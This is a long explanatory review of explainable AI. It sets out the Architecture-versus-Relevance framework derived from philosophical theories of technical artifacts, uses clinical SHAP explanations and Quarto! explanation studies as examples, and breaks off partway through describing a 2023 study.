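# Explainable AI as technical artifact and social actor: explaining how a system is built and what it is for

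## What is being explained, by what, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to make the behaviour or decisions of AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes largely from machine learning. A programmer who writes a rule can say what it does, but a learned model's behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers adjusted using data, and nobody can simply read a reason off those numbers. The book *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that people find it harder to justify relying on such systems' recommendations as the systems grow more complex.

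Some researchers respond by building models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, which work through a chain of questions about the case. Others keep the complex model and add a technique that explains its output. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sixteen studies of hospital staff who had tried tools with such add-on explanations. Most of the tools reported feature importance, meaning how much each input contributed to a prediction. The most common method in healthcare is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

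### One estimate, three readers

Suppose a hospital program estimates a patient's risk of kidney injury after an operation at 30 percent, when the average for its patients is 10 percent. A SHAP explanation divides the 20-point difference among the model's inputs. It might assign +12 to raised creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), +6 to a history of high blood pressure, +5 to age and −3 to the short length of the operation. Added to the average, these figures give the patient's estimated risk (10 + 12 + 6 + 5 − 3 = 30), and they describe the model's arithmetic correctly.

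*Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a medical system used by a practising physician, a medical student and a patient, each for different reasons. In the kidney example, the four numbers on the chart would leave most of each user's question unanswered. The physician has to decide what to do next, and wants to know which of the contributing factors treatment can alter. The student may want to know why creatinine and kidney injury go together, and whether the weight the model gives creatinine matches what textbooks teach. The patient wants to know what 30 percent means and whether it is a reason to postpone the operation.

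There is decent evidence that this happens with physicians. Participants in eight of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed wanted information they could act on. One complained that an explanation included past hypertension: "You're not going to be able to do anything about that." A resident physician said, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works", and asked instead which factors and values to look at, and why. Four studies reported that staff had trouble with SHAP plots or values. The review also found that clinicians treated the contributing features as a list of things to change in the patient, although most of the models were not designed for this. The +12 for creatinine measures how the model weighs a blood value, so it is not evidence that lowering the value would protect the kidneys.

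In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, participants strongly supported SHAP, and most found the display intuitive once someone had clarified the labels and units. This suggests that in some cases readers lack only one piece of knowledge needed to understand the explanation, and that a short answer can supply it.

The sources here offer more recommendations than experiments on explaining AI to patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* advises giving patients a plain-language account of what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, while a pathologist may need evidence traceable to the tissue. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* likewise puts health outcomes and treatment ahead of algorithmic processes in explanations for patients.

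Tailoring an explanation to its reader does not always improve it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or with the bare result, but greater acceptance is good only when the advice is right. In a 2026 experiment on skin disease, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, worked with an AI tool that gave explanations in plain language. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by 14.6 percent with the bare answer and by 21.1 percent with a written explanation, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Physicians resisted the wrong explanations much better. Unlike the kidney chart, these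 explanations were faulty, so the experiment concerns a different failure. Still, it suggests that how good an explanation is depends partly on what its reader already knows.

### The terms

The explainer gives an explanation, the explainee receives it, and the explanandum is the thing explained. In the kidney case, the patient is an explainee and the 30 percent estimate is the explanandum. The explainer might be the program or a nurse with the chart. Schaffer and colleagues object that older definitions make the explainee sound passive, as "receives" does here. They prefer to speak of co-construction, in which explainer and explainee shape the explanation together through questions, feedback and adjustment.

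A technical artifact is an object, physical or digital, that people made to serve a purpose. According to one theory in the philosophy of technology, a full description of such an object must cover both its structure and its function. Researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld, in Germany, have adapted this theory and call the two sides Architecture and Relevance. Architecture is how an artifact is built and how it works, including its components, rules, data and algorithms. Relevance is what it is for and why it matters, including its purposes, uses, consequences and values.

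Paderborn University's *TRR 318* project page gives a hammer as one example of a technical artifact. The hammer's Architecture includes the heavy steel head at the end of a long handle, and its Relevance includes the fact that a carpenter can drive nails with it. The kidney program's Architecture is the list of inputs and the way the model combines them, and its Relevance is the use of its warnings in planning an operation.

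Relevance is deliberately broader than function in the narrow sense. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging the Dual Nature* that complex digital artifacts often affect society well beyond what their makers intended. For example, a video site's recommendation system is meant to suggest the next video, but its effect on how people spend their evenings would also count as Relevance.

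The capital letter distinguishes the term from the ordinary word "relevant", which describes any fact that bears on what somebody wants to know. Facts about Architecture can be relevant in the ordinary sense, and they are most of what an engineer wants to know when looking for a fault in the kidney program.

### The proposal

Schaffer, Terfloth, Carsten Schulte and Heike Buhl, who work in computing education and psychology at Paderborn, draw a design recommendation from these terms. An XAI system is itself a technical artifact, so it too has an Architecture and a Relevance, and a user can ask about either. An explainer who misjudges the user may go on about Architecture when the user needs Relevance, or the reverse. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that an XAI system should hold a representation of its user that covers both knowledge and interest, and that it should record each of them for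 both sides. For the patient in the kidney example, the four entries might look like this:

| | Architecture | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows that the program uses blood results, but not how it weighs them | Knows that the program warns of kidney injury, but not whether a warning affects the operation |
| Interest | Slight: wants to be sure it used the latest blood test | Strong: wants to know what 30 percent means for the decision to go ahead |

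Knowledge and interest need separate entries because a person may not want to learn what they do not know. The resident physician who did not want to know how the algorithm worked presumably had a gap in knowledge about this. A system that tracked only knowledge would try to fill that gap and take up the physician's time.

The researchers derive their proposal from theory and from interviews with nine people who had each explained a board game to someone else, and they have not built the system. *Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, the shorter version of the work by Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, leaves open whether the theory fits every explanation of a technical or digital artifact.

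The argument as stated also has a gap. An artifact can have two sides without every user needing to hear about both, and the resident physician looks like a counterexample. The researchers do hold that complete understanding requires both sides. But a weaker claim can support the recommendation about what to record, which is that users differ in what they know and want on each side, and that an explainer can tell the two sides apart well enough to act on the difference.

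### Two artifacts and two distinctions

So far "the system" has covered two things. Terfloth, Schaffer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adding Why to What?* that in XAI, technical artifacts produce both the decisions that need explaining and the explanations. The explained system is the one whose behaviour somebody wants to understand, here the model that estimates kidney risk. The explaining system gives the explanation, and here it is the software that computes the SHAP values and draws the chart. They can be the same system, as when a chatbot answers a question about its own previous answer.

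The explained system and the explaining system each have their own Architecture and Relevance, and users ask about both. One clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", which is a request for help with the explaining system. A question about why creatinine counts for so much concerns the explained system. Users can also confuse the two, as physicians did in one study in the hospital review by Van Dort and colleagues. They looked at a tool that scored the severity of chest X-rays and also displayed vital signs and laboratory values. They wrongly assumed that those values went into the score, and they had no easy way to tell that they didn't.

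This complicates the proposal a little, because Schaffer and his co-authors mostly write of "XAI" as one artifact with two sides. Where the explained and explaining systems are separate, a full record of the user would need the four entries for each system, although a designer might reasonably keep those for the explaining system short.

Architecture and Relevance are two sides of one artifact. People can also differ in how they regard an explaining system as a whole: as a tool that they operate, or as a partner that they talk to. The two distinctions are independent, but they are easy to confuse because Relevance concerns human purposes and a conversational partner seems the more human way to regard a machine. A clinician who clicks through a SHAP chart treats it as a tool, and may want to understand either the Architecture or the Relevance of the kidney model. A student who chats with an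 explaining system, asks follow-up questions and says "I'm lost" treats it as a partner, and may ask only about the algorithm. In both cases the explaining system has its own structure and function.

Researchers call a system a social actor when it takes a conversational role and people respond to it as a partner. The term doesn't imply that the system has a mind. Rohlfing and colleagues contend that the development of XAI technology has largely ignored such social aspects, and their book is meant to address them.

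### Quarto!

Most of the experiments behind these ideas use Quarto!, a two-player board game by the Swiss mathematician Blaise Müller, and involve no AI. The findings often depend on the game's rules.

The game has 16 pieces and a board of 4×4 squares. Every piece has four traits, each with two possible values:

- tall or short
- light or dark
- round or square
- solid or hollow

Four traits with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and there is one piece for each. Both players use the same pieces. A player wins by completing a row, column or diagonal of four pieces that share at least one trait, such as four hollow pieces of mixed height, shade and shape. If the board fills up first, the game is a draw.

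Each player places a piece chosen by the opponent, then chooses the piece the opponent will place next. Suppose three tall pieces stand in a row and the fourth square is empty. Whoever hands over the next piece must choose a short one, since any tall piece would let the opponent complete the row. As the board fills, safe pieces run out, and a player may have to hand over a piece that lets the opponent win.

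In the researchers' scheme, the Architecture of Quarto! is its pieces, board and rules. Relevance includes strategy, the point of the rules and what makes the game interesting or frustrating. An explainer who says "You choose a piece for your opponent" is describing Architecture, and moves to Relevance by adding "So you have to watch what you give away." This is a looser sense of purpose than in the hammer example, since it covers what players try to do within the game as well as why people play games.

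Terfloth and colleagues chose a game partly because explaining games is an ordinary social activity that people can do without feeling tested. Games also qualify as technical artifacts because people invented them. Quarto! is quick to learn but hard to master, so explanations can differ, yet it is small enough for researchers to compare them. It also requires no specialist knowledge, which makes participants easier to find. The researchers kept the game out of view during the explanations because they expected people to say less about the pieces if they could see them. They also wanted participants' hands free so that they could study gestures.

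Quarto! is convenient to study because it is small, but this also limits how far results from it carry over to AI. As Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge, an explainee needs to hear nearly everything about the game to play it. The user of a complex digital artifact may care about only a few features. Choosing what to leave out is therefore a large part of explaining an AI system, and studies of Quarto! hardly test it. The Paderborn and Bielefeld group planned from the beginning to move on to digital artifacts. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* page, a follow-on project running from January 2026 to June 2029 is to analyse how people explain those artifacts to one another.

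## The theory that artifacts have a structure and a function

The Paderborn and Bielefeld researchers adapted Architecture and Relevance from the dual-nature theory, which Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers developed with colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Kroes and Meijers presented their research programme in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (2002). Philosophers had already written a good deal about function, but almost all of it concerned biology. Kroes and Meijers found this odd, since the concept came from designed objects.

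### Why neither description is enough

Kroes and Meijers argue that a technical artifact needs both a physical and an intentional description. In physical terms, the world consists of objects that interact causally. In intentional terms, it contains agents, mostly people, who represent the world to themselves and act in it. As a technical term, "intentional" covers beliefs and wishes as well as deliberate acts.

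Physics has no concept of function. A physicist could list the mass, shape and hardness of every part of a hammer, and predict exactly what happens when the head meets a nail, without mentioning that the hammer is for driving nails. Kroes and Meijers support this by pointing to judgements of quality. The laws of mechanics apply equally to a good hammer and to one whose head flies off, and the second is bad only in relation to what people want from hammers.

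A functional description, by contrast, leaves out how the artifact works. "Something for driving nails" fits a nail gun as well as a hammer, and doesn't explain how either one drives them. Terfloth and colleagues report that Kroes calls this black-boxing the structure. An artifact also needs a suitable structure to perform its function, so a hammer made of foam can't drive nails.

Kroes and Meijers argue that neither the structural nor the functional description of an artifact is superfluous. This differs from a familiar problem in the philosophy of mind, where a full account of someone's brain states seems to leave nothing for the person's beliefs to explain.

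Kroes (2010), in *Engineering and the dual nature of technical artefacts*, finds support for this theory in the way engineers write, since they use both structural and functional concepts to describe what they make. He treats the dual nature of artifacts as both an epistemological claim about what a person has to know to describe an artifact and a more ambitious, ontological claim about what sort of thing an artifact is. In *Technical Artefacts* (2012), Kroes calls artifacts hybrid objects and argues that their dual nature gives them inherent moral significance.

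Critics have mostly objected to the theory's ontology. Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, praised the Delft project but remarked that the two-fold character of artifacts is difficult even to state precisely. Vaccari (2011) values the work as an account of how people know about certain aspects of design and use, but finds it unpersuasive as metaphysics. This objection is probably not a serious problem for XAI, since someone designing explanations doesn't have to decide whether a hammer has two natures or one nature described in two ways.

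### How an object gets its function

Kroes and Meijers set out a puzzle that their own theory has to solve. It is unclear what a function has to do with anybody's thoughts if it is something added to a physical object, or how it attaches to that particular object if it exists only in the minds of designers and users.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, approach the puzzle through what people do with objects. They define a use plan as a series of considered actions, including handling objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. In one of their examples, a person makes coffee by putting water in the pot, filling the filter with grounds, and so on until there is a fresh cup. An object has a function only relative to such a plan.

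Their theory of function goes by the initials ICE, for its intentional, causal-role and evolutionary conditions. It states when a person is justified in saying that an object has the function of doing something. The person must meet all of these conditions:

- **Intentional:** The person believes that the object has a certain capacity, and that the use plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
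- **Causal-role:** The person can justify both beliefs by some account, such as a scientific theory or test results.
- **Evolutionary:** The person has communicated the plan to others and vouched for those beliefs, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

For example, a doctor might say that aspirin has the function of thinning the blood. The doctor believes that aspirin can prevent clots, and that this is partly why a low daily dose protects patients from cardiovascular problems. Clinical trials justify these beliefs. The doctor also learned the plan for using aspirin from other people, who vouched for it. The name of the evolutionary condition recalls biological theories on which a heart's function depends on its history, but here the history consists of people passing on a plan.

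The conditions distinguish an object's function from the other things it does. A car carries people and also makes noise, but no designer gave noise a role in a plan for using cars. The conditions also require beliefs to be justified but not necessarily true, so an object can have a function that it fails to perform. Houkes and Vermaas need this to explain malfunction. They call use proper when it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, usually because recognised designers drew it up. Those designers can make mistakes, so proper use sometimes fails.

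Proponents of the theory accept, a little uneasily, that what an object is depends on the plan for using it. The same tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes a high dose for a headache and a blood thinner for someone who takes a small dose every day. More awkwardly, river water becomes an artifact when a power station uses it for cooling, and so does Jupiter when engineers use its gravity to speed up a space probe.

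Houkes and Vermaas exclude planets by adding a requirement about origins. On their final definition, an artifact is an object that somebody intentionally produced for some purpose and that has a function in a communicated use plan. The purpose and the function can differ, as when a company makes aspirin as a painkiller and a patient takes it to prevent clots. They concede that philosophers still lack a good analysis of production. If producing something means making it from raw materials, a raft tied together from driftwood doesn't count. If it means physically changing something for a practical purpose, Jupiter counts, because the probe alters its orbit very slightly.

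### Explaining a design backwards

A designer starts with a function and looks for a structure that can perform it. Terfloth and colleagues credit the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder (2007) with the idea that explaining an artifact roughly reverses this process. The explainer starts with the finished structure and traces the design decisions back to the function.

An earlier paper, *Mechanistic artefact explanation* (de Ridder, 2006), works out what an answer to "How does this thing work?" contains. Its main example is Thomas Edison's first phonograph. Someone speaks into a mouthpiece, and the sound makes a thin diaphragm vibrate. A pin at the diaphragm's centre presses dents into metal foil on a turning cylinder. To play the recording, the user turns the cylinder again with a second pin resting in the track. The dents move this pin, which shakes another diaphragm and reproduces the voice.

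This explanation can be top-down or bottom-up. A top-down explanation breaks the overall behaviour into smaller jobs, such as catching the sound, turning it into movement and leaving a lasting mark, and says which part does each job. A bottom-up explanation begins with the parts, their materials and their arrangement, and shows how these produce the overall behaviour. A simple artifact may allow only a bottom-up explanation. A paperclip's job doesn't really divide into smaller ones, so we explain it directly by the springiness of steel. By Hooke's law, F = −kX, the force F with which the wire pushes back is proportional to the distance X it has been bent, up to a limit. The constant k measures the wire's stiffness, and the minus sign means that the force acts against the bending, which is why the clip grips the paper.

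To explain a complex artifact, the explainer has to match a list of functions to a list of parts. One part may serve several functions, and several parts may share one. The lists also affect each other. Edison's patent includes alternative recording devices, one of which presses the shape of a thread into paper while another deposits varying amounts of ink. How "leaving a lasting mark" divides into smaller functions depends on the device, so even a top-down explanation soon has to consider structure.

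De Ridder thinks each kind of explanation can stand alone. Engineers need the bottom-up kind when they choose materials and components, and most other people need only a rough top-down account. He concludes that more detail doesn't necessarily improve an explanation, and the resident physician who did not want to know how the algorithm worked would presumably agree.

Both of de Ridder's kinds of explanation concern how the phonograph works. He leaves out why anyone designed or used it, which he treats as a separate task. That task includes much of what the Paderborn researchers call Relevance. His account therefore helps them more with Architecture, and with linking it to function, than with the wider reasons why an artifact matters.

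The theory needs a small adjustment for broken artifacts. If a paperclip has lost its spring, an explanation of how paperclips work is false of that clip, but it still describes how the clip ought to behave. De Ridder points out that such an explanation can help someone find the fault. Kroes goes further and argues that explanations linking function to structure are intrinsically normative. De Ridder (2006) discusses this claim in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*.

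### The hard problem

An artifact's function does not determine its structure, since foil, thread and ink can all record a voice. Its structure does not determine its function either, since aspirin can be used to relieve pain or to thin the blood. But each limits the other, because some materials cannot hold a recording and some tablets cannot thin the blood. Houkes and Meijers called accounting for this relation the hard problem. According to *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (Vaesen, 2011), they hold that a proper theory of what artifacts are must allow for influence in both directions.

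Two standard ideas from metaphysics don't fully explain how an artifact's structure relates to its function. The first is supervenience, which means that things cannot differ at a higher level without also differing at a lower one. Two chemically identical aspirin tablets can have different functions, so function does not supervene on chemistry. If the lower level also included everyone's beliefs and plans, the claim might be true, but it would explain very little. The second idea is constitution, the relation between a statue and the bronze it consists of. Saying that a piece of metal constitutes a corkscrew doesn't explain why a piece of wax could not.

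Vaccari makes the related objection that the Delft philosophers treat material structure only as a condition for ascribing functions. In *Artefacts as Realizers*, Vaccari and Parente propose defining artifacts by what they bring about instead of by their intended purpose. This definition would suit cases like the video recommender, whose effects go well beyond suggesting the next video.

How an artifact's function relates to its structure in general remains an open problem, but people can often explain how the two relate in a particular system without solving it. For example, if a kidney model never receives the patient's list of medicines, an explainer can point out that it therefore cannot warn when a new drug raises the risk, whatever the hospital says the program is for.

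### Who decides what an artifact is for?

In *The bootstrapped artefact*, Schyfter (2009) objects that the Delft philosophers use function to explain other features of artifacts but never properly explain function itself. Schyfter offers a social explanation. A cat would still exist if everyone stopped calling it a cat, but a group's leader is a leader only because the members treat that person as one. A waiter's corkscrew falls between the two. The shaped metal exists regardless of what people think, but it is a corkscrew only while a community refers to it and uses it as one.

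In Schyfter's view, the corkscrew's function is entirely like leadership. People who had never seen a corked bottle might use the corkscrew as a drill. Communities also set standards that go beyond getting the cork out. A waiter should show guests the label before opening the bottle and should keep bits of cork out of the wine, and a corkscrew that shreds corks is a bad one even if it opens the bottle.

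Much of this is convincing, and Houkes and Vermaas accept some of it when they define proper use by a socially institutionalised plan. But the comparison with leadership goes too far. A community can decide that corkscrews are for opening bottles, but agreeing that a wax corkscrew works doesn't make it work. Schyfter accepts that materials rule out some uses and claims only that they never determine the function.

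Defenders of the dual-nature theory have also raised cases of one-of-a-kind artifacts and of artifact types in which every copy is defective. Edison's first phonograph was for recording voices before there was any community of phonograph users. If a manufacturer sells a new can opener and no copy ever opens a can, nobody has a successful practice of using it, yet buyers who complain that it doesn't work are surely right about what it was for. The ICE conditions can handle both cases, as long as the designer had good grounds for expecting success and told people how to use the artifact.

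The philosopher Beth Preston raises a different difficulty, about how much designers' intentions count. People constantly find new purposes for existing things, and she argues that it then makes no significant difference whether the thing is natural or manufactured. Aspirin fits her point well, since a company can produce it as a painkiller and doctors can still prescribe it to prevent clots. Houkes and Vermaas have an answer, which is to count as a designer anyone who constructs a use plan and communicates it, including a user. This keeps intentions in the theory, but the manufacturer's intentions lose much of their authority. For XAI it means that an explaining system which reports only what the developers had in mind may give a poor account of what a model is now for. (Who gets to settle this inside a hospital or a company is a practical dispute that philosophy won't resolve.)

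### Purposes beyond function

Vaesen accepts that artifacts have a physical and an intentional side but thinks the Delft philosophers reduce the intentional side to function. Microsoft Word, OpenOffice Writer and LaTeX have more or less the same function, since they all produce documents. People still choose between them for reasons such as price, ease of use and compatibility with other software. Some users prefer Writer because they believe in open source, and Microsoft keeps Word's code closed to protect its trade secrets. These features reflect what people want, but describing only the software's function leaves them out.

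Vaesen's most striking example concerns side effects. In the 1920s, a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted facial hair with X-rays. Clients received a four-minute dose to the face, often once a week for several months. The device performed its function, but it also caused skin damage and cancer, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned it in the 1940s.

One could object that the device's real function was *safe* hair removal, which it never performed. Vaesen replies that such conditions could be added indefinitely. A shaver also should not electrocute its user or be as loud as an aeroplane, and a description that listed everything it should not do would be useless. It is better to define function narrowly and record the other considerations separately.

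Vaesen offers this as a complement to the dual-nature theory, and the theory's defenders can accept it as one if they claim only that function is part of an artifact's intentional side, not all of it. The Paderborn researchers' notion of Relevance also goes beyond function to include consequences and values. But Relevance has less definite limits than function, which could make it harder to decide what an explanation should include.

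### Programs

The theory's first examples were things like screwdrivers and skyscrapers. Kroes and Meijers thought that artifacts always seem to be "kickable", and they treated computer programs as a borderline case, sharing some features with technical artifacts and others with social ones such as codes of law. Houkes and Vermaas limit their analysis to material objects. The Paderborn researchers therefore extend the theory to software when they count algorithms and protocols as Architecture.

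Programs understandably looked like a border case. A program consists of statements, as a law does, and people can copy it without using up the original. But it also has effects when someone runs it, as an engine does, and people can't change those effects by agreeing to see them differently.

The main argument does not seem to depend on whether the artifact is a physical object. For example, a program might go through a list of numbers, compare each with its right-hand neighbour, swap the two if the left one is larger, and repeat this until no swaps remain. This description covers every step, but it does not tell a reader whether the program is correct, because the steps put the smallest number first and the customer may have wanted the largest first. Programmers usually write the intended behaviour down in a specification, and when they report a bug, the computer has often carried out the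 instructions perfectly but produced a result that departs from the specification. Similarly, a bad hammer obeys the laws of mechanics but does not do its job well.

De Ridder's two kinds of explanation also apply to software, with one change. He ends a bottom-up explanation at the smallest components on the assembly drawing, because anything below them belongs to natural science. For software, the natural place to stop is the individual instruction, and a programmer can normally leave the electronics to someone else.

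### Trained models

Kroes and Meijers, in a 2006 statement quoted by Vaesen, describe artifacts as "designed physical structures", but it is fair to ask whether anybody designed a trained neural network. Ordinary programs don't raise this problem. Developers choose the network's general form, the data and a measure of error. An optimisation procedure then repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, to reduce the error, so nobody chooses any particular weight.

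A trained model still counts as an artifact under Houkes and Vermaas's definition, at least if one again sets aside their restriction to material objects. The developers produce it intentionally and for a purpose, and the definition does not require them to choose every detail. Houkes and Vermaas hold that designing is mainly constructing and communicating a use plan, and that describing a new object is optional. The kidney program's use plan is to enter the patient's data, read the estimate, and take it into account when planning the operation.

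The model can meet the causal-role condition even though nobody can say in detail how its weights produce the estimate. The condition requires only a justification for believing that the model has the capacity, and good results on the records of earlier patients can provide one. Similarly, doctors gave people aspirin for pain for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and it would be strange to say that aspirin had no function until then.

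The same condition can show when people have given a model a function without justification. Some clinicians in the hospital review read a model's contributing features as things to change in the patient. They were in effect following a second use plan, in which the model recommends treatments, and a record of accurate predictions does not justify that plan. On the ICE account, the clinicians may say that the kidney program has the function of warning about risk, but they have no grounds for saying that it also has the function of choosing a treatment.

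The idea that explaining reverses design fares worse. An explainer can trace some of the kidney model back to decisions, such as including creatinine among the inputs and choosing how to measure error. But the amount of influence creatinine has comes from patterns in the data and the optimisation procedure, and no engineer had a reason for it. De Ridder's top-down and bottom-up explanations remain possible in principle, since he thinks they apply equally well to biological mechanisms, which nobody designed either. With no patent to consult, researchers then have to discover which parts of the network do which jobs, as a physiologist does with an organ.

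This also affects how people find faults. An engineer can say where a phonograph's pin ought to sit, but there is usually no such standard for a single weight in a network. People can judge that the model's estimates are wrong, but that gives them much less help in finding the faulty part.

General-purpose models raise a separate difficulty because people use the same language model to translate letters, write code and summarise reports, whereas a kidney model has one main function. Houkes and Vermaas discussed a similar case in 2009, that of mobile phones with more and more features. They held that such a phone is many things at once because it has a role in many use plans, or perhaps no clear role in any. They regarded this as a curious consequence of their theory rather than a refutation, which seems reasonable for language models too. The model is a translation tool in one plan and a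 programming tool in another, just as the tablet is a painkiller or a blood thinner depending on the plan.

For general-purpose models, the theory has to drop the assumption that an artifact's function can be stated without mentioning a user. Each function needs its own justification, so evidence that a model translates well does not justify using it to calculate drug doses. Malfunction is also relative to a communicated plan for using the model. If a company sells the model as a translation tool and it mistranslates a letter, it has malfunctioned. If someone tries it on a task nobody has recommended it for and gets a bad answer, there is no such plan to judge it by, and "malfunction" may be the wrong word. To explain what a general-purpose model is for, an explainer first has to find out what the user is trying to do with it.

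## How people divide their explanations between construction and purpose

The Delft philosophers worked out what a full description of an artifact has to contain, but they said much less about what people talk about when they explain one to someone else. De Ridder's account of the phonograph, for example, relied on written material such as Edison's patent. When Terfloth and colleagues recorded people explaining Quarto! for *Adding Why to What?*, they knew of no earlier study that had looked for both construction and purpose in everyday explanations.

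### From structure and function to Architecture and Relevance

The words Architecture and Relevance come from computing education. Beginning programmers often write code that runs without understanding why it suits the problem. Carsten Schulte's Block Model, from 2008, sets out what a person has to grasp to understand a program by reading it. Kansas State University's *The Block Model* presents it as a table with three dimensions (the program's text, what happens when it runs, and its goals) and four levels, from single instructions to the whole program. Donaldson and Cutts (2018) describe the text and the running of a program as the model's structural dimensions, so function belongs under goals.

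The sorting program from the discussion of software above swaps neighbouring numbers when the left one is larger. At the level of a single instruction, a reader can find the swap in the text, follow two numbers as they change places, and see that the purpose is to put that pair in order. At the level of the whole program, the goal is a list ordered from smallest to largest. A beginner may understand all of this except the goals. According to Terfloth and colleagues in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, novices tend to get stuck on the structure, while experts move easily between structure and purpose. Teachers can use the table to plan lessons, and Izu, Schulte and colleagues (2019) propose routes through its cells for teaching a complex task.

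In the Block Model, purpose still means only what a piece of code is meant to achieve. Schulte and Budde (2018), in *A Framework for Computing Education*, ask more broadly what computing classes should teach, and argue that the answer depends on why anyone should learn it. Their framework concerns "hybrid interaction systems", in which people and digital systems act together. For example, a lesson on passwords could cover only how to choose a good one or only how a server stores it, but a lesson on what happens when somebody logs in has to cover both.

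In *ARIadne*, Winkelnkemper, Höper and Schulte (2024) turned this approach into a model for explaining digital artifacts. They designed it for the large majority of pupils, who will use digital technology all their lives without becoming computer scientists. The capital letters stand for architecture, relevance and interaction. They avoid the word "function" partly because it already has several other meanings in computing, but mainly because of Vaesen's objection that the concept is too narrow. For example, people choose between messaging apps based on privacy, and developers add encryption to satisfy them, although privacy isn't what a messaging app is for.

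On this model, a messaging app's Architecture includes its servers, its encryption algorithms, and the format in which it stores messages and contacts. Its Relevance includes its purpose, but also the laws that apply to it and the fact that many people now expect their friends to answer within minutes.

Winkelnkemper and his co-authors connect construction and purpose through features, meaning what the artifact does when somebody operates it. In a messaging app, sending text to a chosen person is a feature. The app must be able to do it and people must have a use for it, so a good explanation draws on both construction and purpose. Keeping up a friendship is a goal but not a feature, because the app only moves text between phones. Users can also find features that nobody planned. One woman told the researchers that she had created a WhatsApp group, removed the only other member, and used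 the group for her shopping lists.

How a system is built and what it is for also shape each other over time. Messaging services route messages through a central server, which lets them deliver a message to someone whose phone is off but also lets the company read it. After Edward Snowden revealed government surveillance, public demand for privacy grew and the services came under pressure to encrypt messages end to end. Explaining why the app encrypts messages therefore requires some political history as well as an account of the algorithm.

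Winkelnkemper and colleagues draw the contents of both sides as a cloud because what an explanation has to include often depends on the situation. This works for planning a lesson but is less convenient for researchers who want to count how much of a conversation falls on each side.

### Coding a conversation

To do the counting, Terfloth and colleagues transcribe a conversation and cut it into intonation units. These are short stretches of speech that a speaker delivers as one melodic phrase, often no longer than a clause, and each takes up one line of the transcript. Coders go through the lines with a manual, note who is speaking, and assign codes for Architecture and Relevance. A line can receive either code, both or neither. The examples in *Bridging the Dual Nature* include:

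- **Architecture:** "these pieces have four properties", followed by the list of properties.
- **Relevance:** "what makes this game interesting", followed by the point that you choose your opponent's next piece.
- **Both:** "Quarto! is similar to connect four".
- **Neither:** a greeting in which the speaker gives a name.

Two coders will agree on some lines by luck, so the researchers report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

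κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed every time. In the 2023 study, two people coded every transcript and reached a kappa of 0.80. When each coded four transcripts again three weeks later, their new codes matched their old ones with a kappa of 0.91. These are good results for coding natural speech.

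The researchers also gave the manual to three people who didn't know the theory, and compared their coding of three transcripts with the original. Kappa was only 0.53, which is moderate by the usual standard, although the paper counts it among its good results. The two main coders had refined the manual together over several pilot studies, so they presumably shared an understanding that the text did not fully convey. People can therefore learn to tell Architecture from Relevance reliably, but written definitions alone may not be enough. This matters for the proposal to build the distinction into an explaining system, because the system would have to sort its users' questions in the same way.

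Coding is difficult partly because speakers state the same fact for different reasons. One explainer said, roughly, that if they started now they would have to hand the other person a piece, and the coders marked this as Architecture. The Relevance example about what makes the game interesting contains the same rule, but it ran over five lines of transcript, and a coder who saw only the last line would probably have marked it as Architecture too. The codes therefore record how a speaker presents a fact, and coders need the surrounding lines to judge this.

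The goal of the game is harder to classify as Architecture or Relevance. *Adding Why to What?* assigns the rules of Quarto! to Architecture, and the condition for winning is surely a rule. A computer program that refereed the game would need this condition even though it wouldn't be trying to win. But Terfloth and colleagues list victory conditions under Relevance in the later paper, which also makes sense, since players need them to know what to aim for. If the rule changed so that completing a line lost the game, the pieces and the board would stay the same, but the strategic advice would be wrong.

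How a trained model is built can be hard to separate from what it is for. The measure of error that developers choose for a kidney model, for example, is a formula in the training procedure, but it also reflects what they wanted the model to get right. Games are similar because their rules include the players' aim, whereas a hammer's steel can be described without mentioning nails.

ARIadne would allow a coder to treat the winning condition as a feature and connect it to both construction and purpose, but the coding scheme has no such category. Coders could apply both codes to a segment, but in the 2023 study they did so for fewer than 3 percent of segments, so the choice was apparently clear for most. Still, coding a frequent topic such as the goal differently would change the totals, so comparisons between groups within one study are more reliable than the exact percentages.

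### Twenty explanations of Quarto!

For the 2023 study, the researchers recruited 24 pairs of people, mostly students, and kept 20 pairs. They excluded the others because of language problems, because the explainee already knew the game, Quarto!, or in one case because somebody had left the game in the room. The explainers had learned the game beforehand from a physical copy or an online version. They had played between 0 and 18 rounds, with an average of between five and six. The researchers asked each explainer to explain the game so that the other person would have a chance of winning, and asked the explainee to take an active part. The conversations lasted from about two and a half to sixteen minutes.

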